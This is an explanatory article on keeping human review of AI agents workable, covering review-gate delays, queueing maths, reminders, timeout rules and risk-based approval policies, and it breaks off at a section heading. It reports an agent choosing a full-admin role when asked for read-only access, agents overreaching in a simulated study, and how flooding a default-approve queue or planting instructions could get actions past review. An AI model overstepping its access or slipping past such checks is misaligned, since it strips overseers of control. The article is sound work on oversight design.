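# Keeping human review of AI agents fast enough to be used: delay, reviewer context and learned routing

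## Why human review of AI agents slows work and gets skipped

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works towards a goal by taking actions, such as reading files, running commands, sending messages or changing records, and uses each result to choose the next step. An agent's mistakes can do direct damage, such as deleting the wrong database, whereas a person can ignore a chatbot's bad advice. Organisations that use agents therefore often keep a person in the process, usually through a *review gate*, a point at which the agent must stop until a person or a program approves its next step. The reviewer receives a *review request*, which consists of the proposed action and the information attached to it.

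Most available usage figures are for coding agents, which write and run software. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzes about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. People made about 70% of the decisions on what to do and about 20% of the decisions on how to do it. An instruction led to about ten actions and 2,400 words of output on average, and occasionally to more than a hundred actions. These averages rose with the user's knowledge of the subject, from about five actions and 600 words for novices to twelve actions and 3,200 words for experts. If people had to approve every action, a single instruction would require about ten approvals on average, and experts would be interrupted most.

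### Before, during or after

Requiring approval before an action can prevent a harmful step, but the agent has to wait for an answer. If someone instead watches the agent and interrupts it when needed, the agent doesn't have to wait. But that person has to notice a problem in time, which is hard with one fast agent and nearly hopeless with twenty. Review after the work doesn't delay the agent either, but it can only fix what can still be undone, which includes a bad draft but not an email already sent to a customer.

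Real processes mix these. Nuro, a self-driving technology company, runs research agents overnight, and its engineers have finished pull requests to review by morning, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A pull request is a proposed change to code that takes effect only when someone merges it, so the agents can work overnight unattended while a person still decides whether to merge their changes.

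### What Anthropic measured in its own workforce

The most detailed figures on how long agents wait for people come from *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, October 2026), Anthropic's study of its own staff. It combines employment records, logs of AI use, output counts for particular jobs (code commits, contracts, invoices), a staff survey, Slack activity, calendars and job interviewers' scorecards. The researchers also interviewed 17 employees.

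By August 2026, they found, the agents that employees ran interactively were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. In the research organisation the ratio was 19 to one. Park (2026), in *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화*, a Korean-language guide to the study, lists the definitions behind these ratios. Agent hours include the time of all the helper agents that a session starts, so an engineer with ten agents running in parallel for an hour accounts for ten agent hours. The count leaves out waits of more than 30 minutes but may include shorter ones. Employee hours are headcount times 40 hours a week. The six-to-one ratio is a fair indication of how much agent activity each employee has to keep track of, but a poor measure of how much the agents achieved.

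Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (2026) that agents in interactive sessions spent about 80% of the time waiting for a person. That figure covers more than waiting for approval. It presumably also includes the time between an agent finishing one task and someone giving it another.

It is also unclear how the count treats nights and weekends, because Park gives the 30-minute cut-off for agent hours but no such cut-off for the 80%. An agent that works for five minutes and waits twenty for a reply has spent 80% of its session waiting. So has an agent that works from 2:15 p.m. until its owner goes home at 6 p.m. and gets its answer at 9 a.m. the next day. Twenty-minute waits throughout the day are a review problem, but a single fifteen-hour wait overnight mostly reflects the owner being off work.

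Wilmers and colleagues also estimated how long employees would need to read what their agents write. They converted output tokens, the word fragments that a model produces, at 0.75 words each and assumed a reading speed of 250 words a minute. Hochstein (2026), a writer on software and incidents, highlighted the results by department in the blog post *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*. One week of agent output would take a person 12 hours to read in marketing and communications, 26 in legal and policy, 43 in finance and accounting, and 424 in engineering and research. The engineering and research figure, equivalent to about 6.4 million words, exceeds the 168 hours in a week.

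Nobody needs to read all of that, so it is far too high an estimate of what review requires. But anyone who reviews agents on this scale reads only a selection, so somebody has to choose what to include or build software to do it.

Agents do little to help reviewers tell urgent requests from trivial ones. One Anthropic engineer likened them to children who raise the same alarm over an unopened juice box and a bleeding finger. Hochstein connects this to an older finding from automation research that a machine needs some model of what people are doing and what they know to coordinate well with them. Without such a model, an agent cannot judge when to interrupt.

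Employees have responded by building tools to manage the agents, which the authors call "meta-work". For example, one agent sorts requests from other agents, and another reviews the output of a colleague's agent in a loop. The share of such work in interactive sessions rose from 10% to 22%, based on an automatic classifier that used one-line summaries of 2,000 chats to judge which ones concerned managing agents. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring; Experts Question the Report* (2026), which relays a Guardian article, reports this as 22% of employees' time, but the classifier did not measure time.

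### How far to trust the numbers

All of this comes from Anthropic, which sells the product in question. The company published no raw data with the study, so outsiders cannot reproduce the results. Bot Mutiny reported that researchers quoted in the Guardian questioned Anthropic's motives, at a time when the newspaper thought the company might list its shares within weeks. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) had made a similar point about earlier research from Anthropic, which has an interest in making its technology look revolutionary. The company also benefits from the idea that people are the bottleneck, because it offers automatic approval.

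Anthropic's staff are also unusual. In an earlier study of its engineers, Anthropic acknowledged that they have early access to the newest tools, work in a relatively stable field, and help build the technology under study.

Hochstein raises the objection that matters most for the design of review, which is that the paper never discusses whether keeping agents busy is important to the business. An idle agent is different from an idle employee. If nobody will use a result until Thursday, a wait on Tuesday does almost no harm.

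The study offers indirect evidence that the agents' work was worth having. Wilmers and colleagues compared 192 engineers who adopted agents with 74 who did not, and the adopters' code output rose considerably. Engineers deleted or reverted agent-written code no more often than code written by people. But adoption was not random, as Wilmers and colleagues acknowledge, and more code need not mean more value. The comparison also does not isolate the effect of shorter waits. A company that made lowering the 80% figure a target could easily have its reviewers working on answers nobody was waiting for.

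Evidence from other companies is more limited. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 businesses. As Faisal notes in *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* (2026), all were Anthropic customers, and the researchers chose them for range and did not claim they represent the economy.

Some interviewees called one form of the problem the "Claude grenade". A heavy user of AI generates seven pages of instructions and sends them to the IT team, or has Claude write to the whole company. This takes the sender seconds, but each recipient may need more than ten minutes to work out what the message is about, according to a Chinese account of the interviews, 虎嗅网's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026). At one company, the chief investment officer discovered that an AI-generated financial forecast rested on outdated assumptions. Law firms now use the review of AI drafts to train junior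 lawyers, who build judgement by going through the drafts with senior colleagues.

Start-up founders say their agents may finish in the middle of the night or stop with a question, then wait for somebody to look, according to a Wall Street Journal article quoted in Blockworks' *Friday Charts*. These are anecdotes without measured delays, but they make it less likely that the shortage of attention is unique to Anthropic.

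### Switching the check off

People who find a review gate in their way tend to remove it. In its manual mode Claude Code asks the user for permission before it runs shell commands, which are instructions to the operating system and can do anything from listing a folder to wiping a disk. In August 2026 Anthropic published figures on what users do about these prompts:

- By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow-rule, a standing instruction to let certain shell commands through without asking. The share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks.
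- 62% of users had either switched to the mode that bypasses permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.
- 25% of interactive sessions started with the permission checks already off.

Some of this is sensible, since a developer loses nothing by letting the program list a folder's contents without asking. The 62% includes both that developer and one who turned off every check, as well as people who did either only once. The 25% is a share of sessions, so a minority of heavy users could account for much of it.

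The allow-rules are harder to justify because many are so broad. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% have rules that allow anything run in an interpreter such as Python. The effect is nearly the same, because a Python script can also delete files or send data out. The announcement is unclear about whether these are percentages of all users or only of those with a rule. If they are percentages of all users, hardly anyone who wrote a rule wrote a narrow one.

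Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing the prompts with an automatic check, so it had a reason to make the manual system look bad. Gusto, a payroll software company and Anthropic customer, gives the same account, although in the same announcement. It says it adopted the automatic check because "permission fatigue" was pushing its engineers towards bypassing the prompts.

Leaving the approval prompts on does not guarantee careful review either. Users approve 97% of them, but that rate alone is weak evidence of carelessness, because most of the commands are probably harmless and a careful reviewer would approve those too. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude submits for approval. Plans may give people more to disagree with, but users evidently can refuse a request when it is worth reading. In Anthropic's own experiment, paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands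 that appeared among routine ones.

### Two failures, and the words for them

A review process can fail by holding up work or by approving requests without checking them, and the obvious fix for either problem tends to cause the other. Staff who are told to clear a backlog will approve requests quickly without reading them. If a manager then requires a second signature, the backlog will return, because waits lengthen steeply once requests arrive nearly as fast as people can answer them. Speed and approval counts can look good even when the review is worthless, so whoever runs the process has to measure delay and the quality of decisions together.

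Suppose a customer-service agent proposes a £4,000 refund. A *router* decides whether to approve the refund, block it or send it to a person. The router may be a fixed rule, such as a £500 limit, or a trained model. Sending the case to a person is *escalation*, and *learning to defer* means training a model to predict when a person will decide a case better than the software. *Handoff latency* is the time between the agent's request for a decision and the moment it resumes work with the answer, including both the time the request sits unread and the time somebody spends on it.

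A *miss* is a fraudulent refund that goes through, whether a person or a program let it pass. A *false alarm* is a legitimate refund that the router blocks or escalates. *Reviewer capacity* is the number of requests a reviewer can judge in a given period before accuracy falls, which may be far below the number they can click through. *Rubber-stamping* is approving requests without examining them.

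The *approval record* is the stored evidence of who or what approved the refund, what information they had, and what the approval covered, such as this payment only or every refund to the same customer. An *audit sample* is a set of automatically approved cases that the company later selects for careful human review, to have some chance of finding the misses among refunds that no person saw.

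## Measuring and cutting the delay before a decision

Anyone who wants to shorten handoff latency has to find out which part of it is long. Suppose an agent asks at 10:00 for permission to pay a £4,000 refund and pays it at 10:40. A reminder would help if nobody noticed the request until 10:35, but it would only annoy a reviewer who noticed it at once and had ten other requests to answer first.

### Timing the parts

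| Part of the delay | Starts when | Ends when |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | the agent stops and asks | a reviewer first sees the request |
| Wait for a free reviewer | a reviewer first sees the request | the person who will decide opens it |
| Understanding | that person opens it | they begin to answer |
| Decision | they begin to answer | they submit the answer |
| Restart | they submit the answer | the agent takes its next step |

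Six timestamps are enough to fill in the whole table. The one that separates understanding from deciding is the least reliable, because reviewers often make up their minds before they touch the form. A team that can't log it loses little by treating the two parts as one. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance for companies that build agents on Amazon's cloud services, recommends logging when the notification went out and when the reviewer responded. Those two times are a sensible minimum for an audit, but they combine the first four parts into one measurement and leave out the restart.

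When a reviewer sends a request back with a question, that creates a second handoff, which needs its own timestamps. This may happen more often with AI-written work. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 code review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on human-written code.

Automatic reviews can make the wait for human review look shorter than it is. In *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026), the median AI reviewer responded one to five minutes after a pull request opened, so a log that counts any response as a first review will show almost no waiting. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by timing from the first response by a person other than the author. Its data covered 196,212 pull requests from one software company, and bots accounted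 for about 38% of the review entries.

Some of an agent's waiting has nothing to do with people. *My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting* (Blahunka, 2026) accounts for every second of a 14.6-hour night in which coding agents built 11 features for an iPhone app. Tool calls were timed from logged start to logged result, other time within a turn counted as the model working, and time after a turn ended counted as idle. An AI agent sorted the time from the logs and estimated that about 10% would be in the wrong category. The model was working for 26% of the night, and test runs and builds took up part of the rest. Faster human review could not have recovered any of that remaining time, because another agent approved the plans and merged the features. After a few changes, the next run produced twice as many features.

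In the summary of Quiroz-Gutierrez's article, Anthropic's 80% is a share of session delays, which could be much less time than 80% of total session time.

Medians are a poor guide to any of these delays because a minority of very slow cases barely moves them. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) covers pull requests by coding agents on GitHub. Those that touched security had a median review latency of 3.9 hours and a mean of 97 hours, or about four days. The median for the others was under seven minutes, so a single median for all pull requests would have hidden the delays in security cases.

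Meta (2022) had the same experience with its own engineers. In early 2021 the median proposed change waited only a few hours for review, which the code review team thought was pretty good, but the slowest quarter took up to a day. Engineers whose slowest quarter of changes took longer were less satisfied with review, so the team made the 75th percentile its target. It also tracked "Eyeball Time", the total time reviewers spent looking at a change, to catch reviewers getting faster by rubber-stamping.

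Requests that nobody answered have no end time, and a report that covers only answered requests will leave out the worst cases. A team should therefore report the number of requests still open and the age of the oldest, alongside the median and 90th-percentile delay.

### Why waits grow so steeply

In queueing theory, Little's law states that the average number of requests waiting for review equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average wait. It holds for almost any stable queue. If 24 requests arrive an hour and each waits 8 minutes, an average of 3.2 are waiting. A team that can count its queue but has poor timestamps can estimate the average wait by dividing the average number of waiting requests by the arrival rate.

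The second result predicts the wait itself. Suppose requests arrive at an average rate λ, and one reviewer who does nothing else can handle μ an hour. The reviewer is busy for a fraction ρ = λ/μ of the time, called the utilisation. A new request has to wait for everything already in the system, which on average is λ × (W + 1/μ) requests by Little's law, where W is the average wait and 1/μ the average handling time. Each of them takes 1/μ to clear. So W = λ × (W + 1/μ)/μ, which rearranges to

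W = ρ / (μ − λ)

A reviewer who needs two minutes a case on average can handle 30 an hour. (Whether anyone can judge 30 an hour well is another matter.)

| Requests per hour | Share of time busy | Average wait | Average number waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 50% | 2 minutes | 0.5 |
| 24 | 80% | 8 minutes | 3.2 |
| 28.5 | 95% | 38 minutes | 18 |

Increasing requests from 24 to 28.5 an hour adds 19% to the work but raises the average wait from 8 minutes to 38. Removing 4.5 unnecessary requests an hour brings the wait back to 8 minutes. At 30 or more requests an hour, the wait has no stable average, and the backlog grows for as long as the requests keep coming.

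Even at 24 requests an hour, waits vary widely. If the reviewer takes requests in order, half wait less than 5 minutes, but one in twenty waits more than 27 minutes.

The formula assumes that requests arrive at random and independently of each other, and that handling times follow an exponential distribution, with many short cases and a few long ones. If every case took exactly two minutes, the waits would be half as long. If a few very long cases pushed the standard deviation to four minutes, the wait at 24 requests an hour would be 20 minutes instead of 8.

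Agents probably violate the assumption about arrivals more severely. One instruction can start a dozen helper agents that all reach a review gate together. Suppose 12 requests arrive at once, every hour on the hour. The reviewer is busy only 40% of the time, and the formula gives an average wait of 1.3 minutes. But the first request has no wait, the last waits 22 minutes, and the average is 11. Planning reviewer numbers from a daily average will underestimate these waits, so arrivals should be plotted by the minute first.

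### Remedies and what they cost

Pooling reviewers shortens waits considerably without requiring anyone to work faster. When two reviewers have separate queues, each receiving 24 requests an hour, people wait 8 minutes. If the reviewers share one queue of 48 requests an hour, both are busy 71% of the time and the average wait falls to about 3.6 minutes, because neither sits idle while requests pile up for the other.

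In a shared queue, everyone can leave a request for somebody else. *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (2023) reports a randomised experiment at Meta in which naming one reviewer, instead of only a team, cut review time by 11.6%. Software can keep most of the benefits of both pooling and naming a reviewer by holding requests in one queue and assigning each to a named person when that person becomes free. Pooling also helps little when reviewers cannot judge each other's cases, as with a finance specialist and a database administrator. Meta's attempt to spread reviews more evenly across its staff had mixed results.

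*Priority classes* let urgent requests go first, which makes the others wait longer. If 6 of the 24 requests an hour are urgent and the reviewer always takes those next, they wait 2 minutes on average and the others wait 10, so the overall average is still 8 minutes. Priority classes are worth using when delay does much more harm for some requests than for others, but they stop working once people learn to mark everything urgent.

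*Batching* means answering requests in groups at set times, so the reviewer doesn't have to keep interrupting other work and finding their place again. Checking once an hour adds half an hour to the average wait before a review begins, which is worth accepting for work that nobody needs until the next day. *Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) describes having coding agents sort a batch of pull requests by risk, then spending a few minutes confirming the ones the agents rate as safe and reading the dangerous ones carefully. Meta tried a related idea, offering reviewers another suitable change as soon as they finished one. Review actions per day rose 17%, though an action could be as small as clicking accept.

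*Reminders* have the best evidence. *Nudge* (Maddila, Upadrasta and colleagues, 2020) reports a randomised trial on 12,356 overdue pull requests at Microsoft. Those without a reminder stayed open for 197 hours on average. A basic reminder, sent when a request had been open longer than a model predicted, cut the average to 113 hours. A targeted version, which checked whether anybody was already working on the request and addressed the person holding it up by name, cut it to 78 hours.

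The model predicted only slightly better than guessing the mean every time, with an average error of 33 hours instead of 36. The larger difference was in whether people found the reminders useful. Recipients rejected more of the basic reminders than they welcomed, and one complained that the reviewer was causing the delay. Recipients responded positively to 73% of the targeted reminders. Complaints about these came from people who had been on holiday or were waiting for a different change to go through first.

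Reminders don't create reviewer time, as Maddila and colleagues acknowledge, so anyone who responds to one puts off something else. The Microsoft trial measured how soon pull requests closed, not review quality, and some closed because their authors abandoned them. Meta's reminder bot had a smaller effect. Average review time fell 7%, excluding weekends, and 12% fewer changes waited longer than three days. However, Meta measured this over all changes, whereas the Microsoft trial covered only overdue ones.

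*Backup reviewers* help when the first reviewer is asleep, on holiday or in a meeting, because the request goes to them after a set time. The backup usually knows less about the case, and if the software doesn't withdraw the request from the first reviewer, two people may do the same work or give different answers.

*Limits on open requests* stop one busy agent from filling the review queue and delaying other agents' requests. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar limit on software that makes routine code changes from preset instructions. Each set of instructions has a daily cap of between 10 and 2,000 automatically approved changes, with higher caps for sets that have a good record. A cap on requests to people works in the same way. It shortens the visible queue, but some of the waiting moves to agents that must hold their requests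 until they are allowed to submit them. The total wait falls only if agents ask for less or combine related steps into one request.

*Debunking the Myths of Code Velocity*, a doctoral dissertation, found no evidence that small code changes get through review faster. That makes sense if most of the delay comes before anybody starts reading. Smaller requests should still be easier to understand, and they are often recommended, including by Osmani for code.

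A reviewer can sometimes answer in advance. Boonstra (2026), in *When AI writes the code, who reviews it?*, describes a Google team spread across time zones whose reviewers approve a change on condition that it passes its tests, which removes a 12-hour delay. The reviewer has to be sure that the tests cover their concerns. The same team set quiet hours so that requests don't reach people in the evening or at weekends, and it accepts some longer waits to protect its reviewers.

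### Letting the agent carry on, and saving its place

An agent waiting for an answer about one refund can handle other customers' requests in the meantime, which doesn't shorten the wait but reduces the amount of work it holds up. Continuing with work that depends on the answer is riskier. Boonstra's team ended up with one pull request that needed a second, which needed a third, which was stuck with a reviewer in another time zone. By the end of the week, nobody could test the feature as a whole. While waiting, agents should work only on tasks that would still make sense after a refusal, or on drafts that can be discarded without losing much work.

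If the answer may take hours, the agent shouldn't stay running. The software that controls it can save its state and shut it down. On AWS this works as follows:

1. The workflow reaches the review gate, creates a task token (a unique code for this paused run) and stops.
2. The software stores the material for the decision and then notifies the reviewer through an approval application.
3. The reviewer approves or refuses in the application, which sends the answer back with the token.
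4. The workflow uses the token to find the paused run and continues from the same point.

The saved state has to include the exact proposed action, the task history and the results of completed steps. Without those results, a restarted agent may repeat work or even a payment. Keeping the process running during the review instead is risky. One of Amazon's services for hosting agents ends a session after 15 minutes without a response to its health checks, so if an agent blocks those checks while it waits for a reviewer, its session may end before the answer arrives.

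Circumstances can also change during the pause. In Boonstra's example, a colleague renames a function in a shared file while an agent works from yesterday's copy, and the agent then writes code that calls the function by its old name. In the refund case, another employee may have paid the customer by phone while the request sat in the queue. Before acting, the software should recheck the facts the approval depended on and ask for a new decision if any have changed. It should also give the payment a unique reference so that retrying after a crash can't pay the customer twice.

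### When nobody answers

Every review gate needs a rule for what happens when no reviewer responds. Without one, the agent may wait forever, and AWS lists leaving it out as a common mistake. Systems usually set two time limits. After the first, the request goes to a backup reviewer or a manager. After the second, the software takes a preset action, typically refusing the request.

Approving requests by default when the reviewer doesn't respond guarantees that work never stalls, but a lack of response doesn't show whether the action is safe. The reviewer may have read the request and had no objection, or may never have seen it. Reviewers also leave more requests unanswered as the queue grows, so the check weakens when the most requests are coming in.

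If the software in the worked example approves any request that the reviewer hasn't opened within 30 minutes, about one in 7,000 gets through unread at 15 requests an hour. That share rises to one in 120 at 24 an hour, one in 26 at 28.5, and half at 60, which is twice what the reviewer can handle. An attacker with influence over an agent could get requests approved unread by flooding the queue or by waiting until the reviewer had gone home.

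Meta has a safer way to approve changes when nobody responds. According to Adams and colleagues, automated changes that pass its eligibility rules, a risk score and an AI review take effect after a delay, during which a person can still reject them. A change that nobody looks at has still passed those other checks, whereas default approval at a gate where the person is the only check lets an action through unchecked.

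Refusing an action can also do harm. If an agent is trying to stop a failing server from corrupting data, waiting for an absent reviewer may do more damage than the proposed fix. The fallback for such cases should be a limited, reversible action that people agreed on beforehand, such as pausing writes to the database. Requiring approval before the first step of a sequence also helps, because a refusal halfway through a transfer can leave the records inconsistent.

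The log should record a timed-out request as timed out, with no reviewer's name attached. If many requests time out at the same hours, the team needs reviewers on duty at those hours more than it needs a longer time limit.

### Code review since AI began writing the code

Most of this research measures how long people take to review finished pull requests, a slower and more elaborate task than approving one step of a running agent. It is still the best evidence on what happens when AI multiplies the number of requests while the number of reviewers hardly changes.

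The software company that He and colleagues studied told its engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their output of pull requests. By April 2026, the volume of pull requests had reached 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5 times, so each reviewer handled about twice as many. The 90th-percentile time from first commit to merge rose through 2025 to a peak of about 66 hours, then fell in early 2026.

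Pull requests on which a person wrote comments still took longer than before the surge. Their 90th percentile delay rose from 63 hours before the surge to a peak of about 114, and was still around 73 in 2026. Meanwhile, the share of merged pull requests that received this kind of review fell from a peak of about 48% to 21%. The company reduced its overall delay mainly by sending fewer changes to people, so the drop in the overall figure doesn't show that review became faster.

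He and colleagues also compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. Those labelled as AI-written waited about 15% longer for a first human response and then took about 20% longer to merge. The AI-labelled pull requests did not go through more rounds, which conflicts with the 11.8% figure from the review conversations. The company applied the labels itself, and the labelled changes may have been harder in ways that size doesn't capture.

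At Meta, the number of changes per developer rose 51% in a year and the lines per change more than doubled. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, though Adams and colleagues don't say by how much. They say Meta's automatic reviewer cut the median time to close a change by "over 330%" compared with human review. A duration can't fall by more than 100%, so they presumably mean that human-reviewed changes took more than four times as long. The automatic reviewer approves only changes it rates as low-risk, and people would also have approved many of those quickly.

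*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests in public projects during 2025. The median time from a pull request's submission to its review rose from 3.9 hours in each person's earlier reviews to 13.5 hours in the later ones. The reviewers also wrote fewer comments and approved more often, which suggests that the added time was spent waiting for a reviewer, not reading. This can't be confirmed because the data doesn't show when a reviewer first opened each request.

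Other studies of public projects seem to show the opposite. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that the median agent pull request merged faster than the median human one in every month studied, and *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests were also faster on average. But people reviewed a smaller share of the agents' work, and changes that skip review merge quickly. He and colleagues also compare similar pull requests, which these studies don't do. An agent's pull request may be a small fix merged by the same person who asked for it.

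The most widely quoted numbers come from Faros, which sells software for measuring engineering teams. Its *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026), which draws on 22,000 developers, reports that median review time rose more than fivefold as teams went from low to high AI use. A companion article, *AI is making engineers faster. So why does everything feel slower?*, gives the exact rise as 441.5% and adds that the time to a first review rose 156.6%. Osmani thinks the effects are too large and consistent to dismiss but warns that Faros has a commercial interest in them.

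Faros's method is a bigger problem than its motive. It compared each team's two quarters of lowest AI use with its two quarters of highest use, so it counted the effects of anything else that changed in between, such as layoffs or a new review policy, as effects of AI. It reported only measures that had a statistically significant correlation with AI use, so readers can't see which ones didn't. It also gave the changes as percentages without the underlying hours, and a fivefold rise from ten minutes would matter much less than one from a day.

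Faros' *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* compares the 441% with a 91% rise in the company's previous report and labels the change "bottleneck deepening". The two reports cover different sets of companies, and Faros warns elsewhere against inferring precise trends between them. AI agents opened fewer than 1% of the pull requests in the 2026 data. The figures therefore reflect people submitting more code with AI's help, and are of little use for estimating how long an agent waits at a review gate.

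## Sorting decisions by consequence before anyone is asked

An organisation can shorten its review queue by setting a fixed policy, before the agent starts work, that sends only certain kinds of action to a person. AWS recommends writing the policy as plain rules. If a language model sorted the requests instead, and read the same emails and web pages as the agent, instructions planted there could cause it to rate a dangerous request as harmless.

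### Rating each action

The policy starts from a list of everything the agent can do with its tools and credentials, including things nobody intends it to do. For each action, someone who knows the business assesses how reversible it is, how much harm it could do, who it would affect and whether the user asked for it.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) treats reversibility as the most important criterion because it limits an error to a temporary setback. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) count an action as fully reversible only if a complete record of the earlier state exists, whoever acted can restore that state alone, and nobody outside has seen or acted on the change. A sent email fails the last condition even if the sender can delete it.

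An undo command can also do damage. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, restoring the saved copy of a file erased a colleague's later edits in all eight cases that had them. Merging the two versions kept the colleague's work when the edits were in separate paragraphs, but when they were on the same line, the software left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

A harm scale is easier to apply if it includes examples. When Anthropic graded coding sessions from 0 to 10, overwriting a scratch file scored 0, deleting rows from a production database 7, and leaking a company's entire source code 10. It also matters who the action affects, because a customer may act on a mistake before anyone notices it, while a team can usually correct its own draft.

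Whether the user asked for an action depends more on the particular case than on the type of action. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had a simulated agent book an airport ride, which the user wanted, and try to buy a lounge pass, which nobody had mentioned. The request must also come from someone with authority, so a customer's demand for £4,000 does not authorise the company to pay it.

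For actions with a price, simple arithmetic shows where approval starts to pay. Let p be the share of proposed refunds that are wrong, c the share of wrong ones that a reviewer catches, H the loss from a wrong refund and r the cost of one review. Approval saves p × c × H on average, so it is worth having only when

H > r / (p × c)

If 1% of refunds are wrong, reviewers catch 40% of those and a review costs £2 of staff time, the threshold is £500. If tired reviewers catch only 10%, it rises to £2,000. The formula leaves out delay, which raises the threshold, and harm that money can't repair, which lowers it.

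### A worked policy

Each action then gets one of five treatments:

- **Allow:** the agent acts and the software logs it.
- **Allow with undo:** the software saves the earlier state first and tells someone who can restore it.
- **Review afterwards:** the agent acts, and a person checks the action soon enough to correct it cheaply.
- **Approve first:** the agent stops at a review gate.
- **Never allow:** the agent's account lacks the permission, so a person has to do it.

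When the law requires a person to decide, the agent must stop regardless of the ratings. The table shows how the treatments apply to a customer-service agent for an online shop.

| Action | Can anyone undo it? | Harm if wrong | Whom it affects | Did someone with authority ask? | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the order under discussion | Nothing to undo | Small | Nobody, if the data stays inside | Yes, as part of the job | Allow |
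| Edit a file in its own work folder | Yes, from a saved version | Small | The team | Yes, as part of the job | Allow with undo |
| Email a standard delivery update | No | Some confusion | One customer | Yes, as part of the job | Review afterwards |
| Email an offer or an admission of fault | No | Could commit the company | One customer and the company | Rarely | Approve first |
| Refund up to £500 | Partly | Up to £500 | The company | Yes, within a daily total | Review afterwards |
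| Refund more than £500 | Partly | Thousands of pounds | The company | Not yet | Approve first |
| Give another program access to customer records | Access yes, copied data no | Large | Many customers | Only if an administrator did | Approve first |
| Delete the customer database | Only from a backup | Severe | Every customer | No | Never allow |

Emails and refunds each have two rows because the same tool can do something trivial or serious. Waghmare and Sufi's default is stricter on email, classing any intended message to an outsider as irreversible, so the agent may never send one on its own. A shop that sends thousands of delivery updates a day would probably accept an occasional wrong one.

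The rules for access are strict because an agent, or an attacker controlling it, can use a new permission to take further actions. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) sorts agents' actions into twelve classes and describes changes to access as "irreversible and risk-amplifying". The agent may not delete the database because it has no reason to, and because restoring a backup would lose every order placed since the backup was made.

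Other people would fill in some rows differently. Sufi rated 148 tools, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions, and matched the existing draft ratings on only 75. Sufi's ratings were stricter on 67 of the other 73. A policy should therefore give the reason for each rating, so later readers can see which assumption they disagree with.

People tend to put "approve first" in every row. Yan had 35 people without a software background set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. An agent then worked through a simulated day in which 7 of its 18 actions went beyond its task. People with rules blocked 40% of these overreaching actions, while a second group that was asked about every action blocked 60%.

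The rules cut the number of prompts from 18 to about 11. But of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead, a person approved 133 when asked, and only 15 ran under an "allow" rule. The study doesn't establish why people with rules were more lenient. Some of them joined in a later round of recruitment, so assignment was not fully random. The "never" rules blocked 31 overreaching actions, though most of these rules covered private data, which the agent had no legitimate reason to read that day.

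### Making approval unnecessary

Sorting actions by consequence can still leave many approval requests. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 ordinary agent runs through a policy that requires approval for everything except reads and fully reversible changes. The policy would have stopped the agents 1,904 times, at about 22% of their actions. A cruder rule that only separates reads from writes would have stopped them 1,895 times.

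By contrast, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates that only 0.8% of the actions agents take through its public interface are irreversible. The 22% also includes actions that people can reverse with some effort or expense, and it comes from benchmark tasks, which may involve more payments and messages than usual. Still, a team that wants far fewer stops has to make the actions themselves safer.

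*Isolated environments* are copies of a system with no connection to the real one. The agent can run any command there because the worst outcome is a ruined copy, and a person only has to decide what may leave the environment. The isolation has to include the network, or the agent could send data out. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a milder version for scientific computing. The agent reads freely and works within the user's project folder, but must always ask before submitting a workflow.

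*Narrow credentials* give the agent's account only the permissions its task needs, ideally with an expiry time. Anthropic reports that Claude was once asked to set up read-only access to billing and chose a role with full administrative control, which Anthropic's automatic check blocked. If the agent's account lacks permission to grant that role, the attempt fails without anyone having to catch it.

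Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026), in *Agent-Native Applications*, tested such limits in a prototype. In 75 runs, every agent could see every tool but had permission to use only some of them. The software refused all 187 actions that agents attempted outside their permissions, but a limit that is too generous would still let harmful actions through.

*Spending limits* need a running total as well as a cap on each payment. Eight refunds of £499 each pass a £500 limit but add up to almost £4,000. Hsu and colleagues also list caps on how fast an agent can make transactions, which give people time to notice a problem.

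*Previews* list what a command would change without changing it. Software can often check that list. If a clean-up should remove three duplicate records and the preview lists 40,000, the software can stop the command before it reaches a reviewer.

*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends using a reversible version of an action whenever the task permits, such as saving an email as a draft or moving a file to a recycle bin. Teams may have to build the rollback mechanism themselves, since *Always-On Agents* (2026) found one in only 27 of the 435 works it surveyed. Saved copies are also of limited use. In Waghmare and Sufi's replay, copying private files before the agent added to them removed only one of the 1,904 stops.

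*Delayed execution with a cancel button* holds an action before it runs, for example an email for ten minutes or a refund until the evening's payment run. Reviewers need to act only if something is wrong. Like any approval by default, this method suits only actions the company would accept if nobody reviewed them.

### Approving an action, a plan, a mandate or a result

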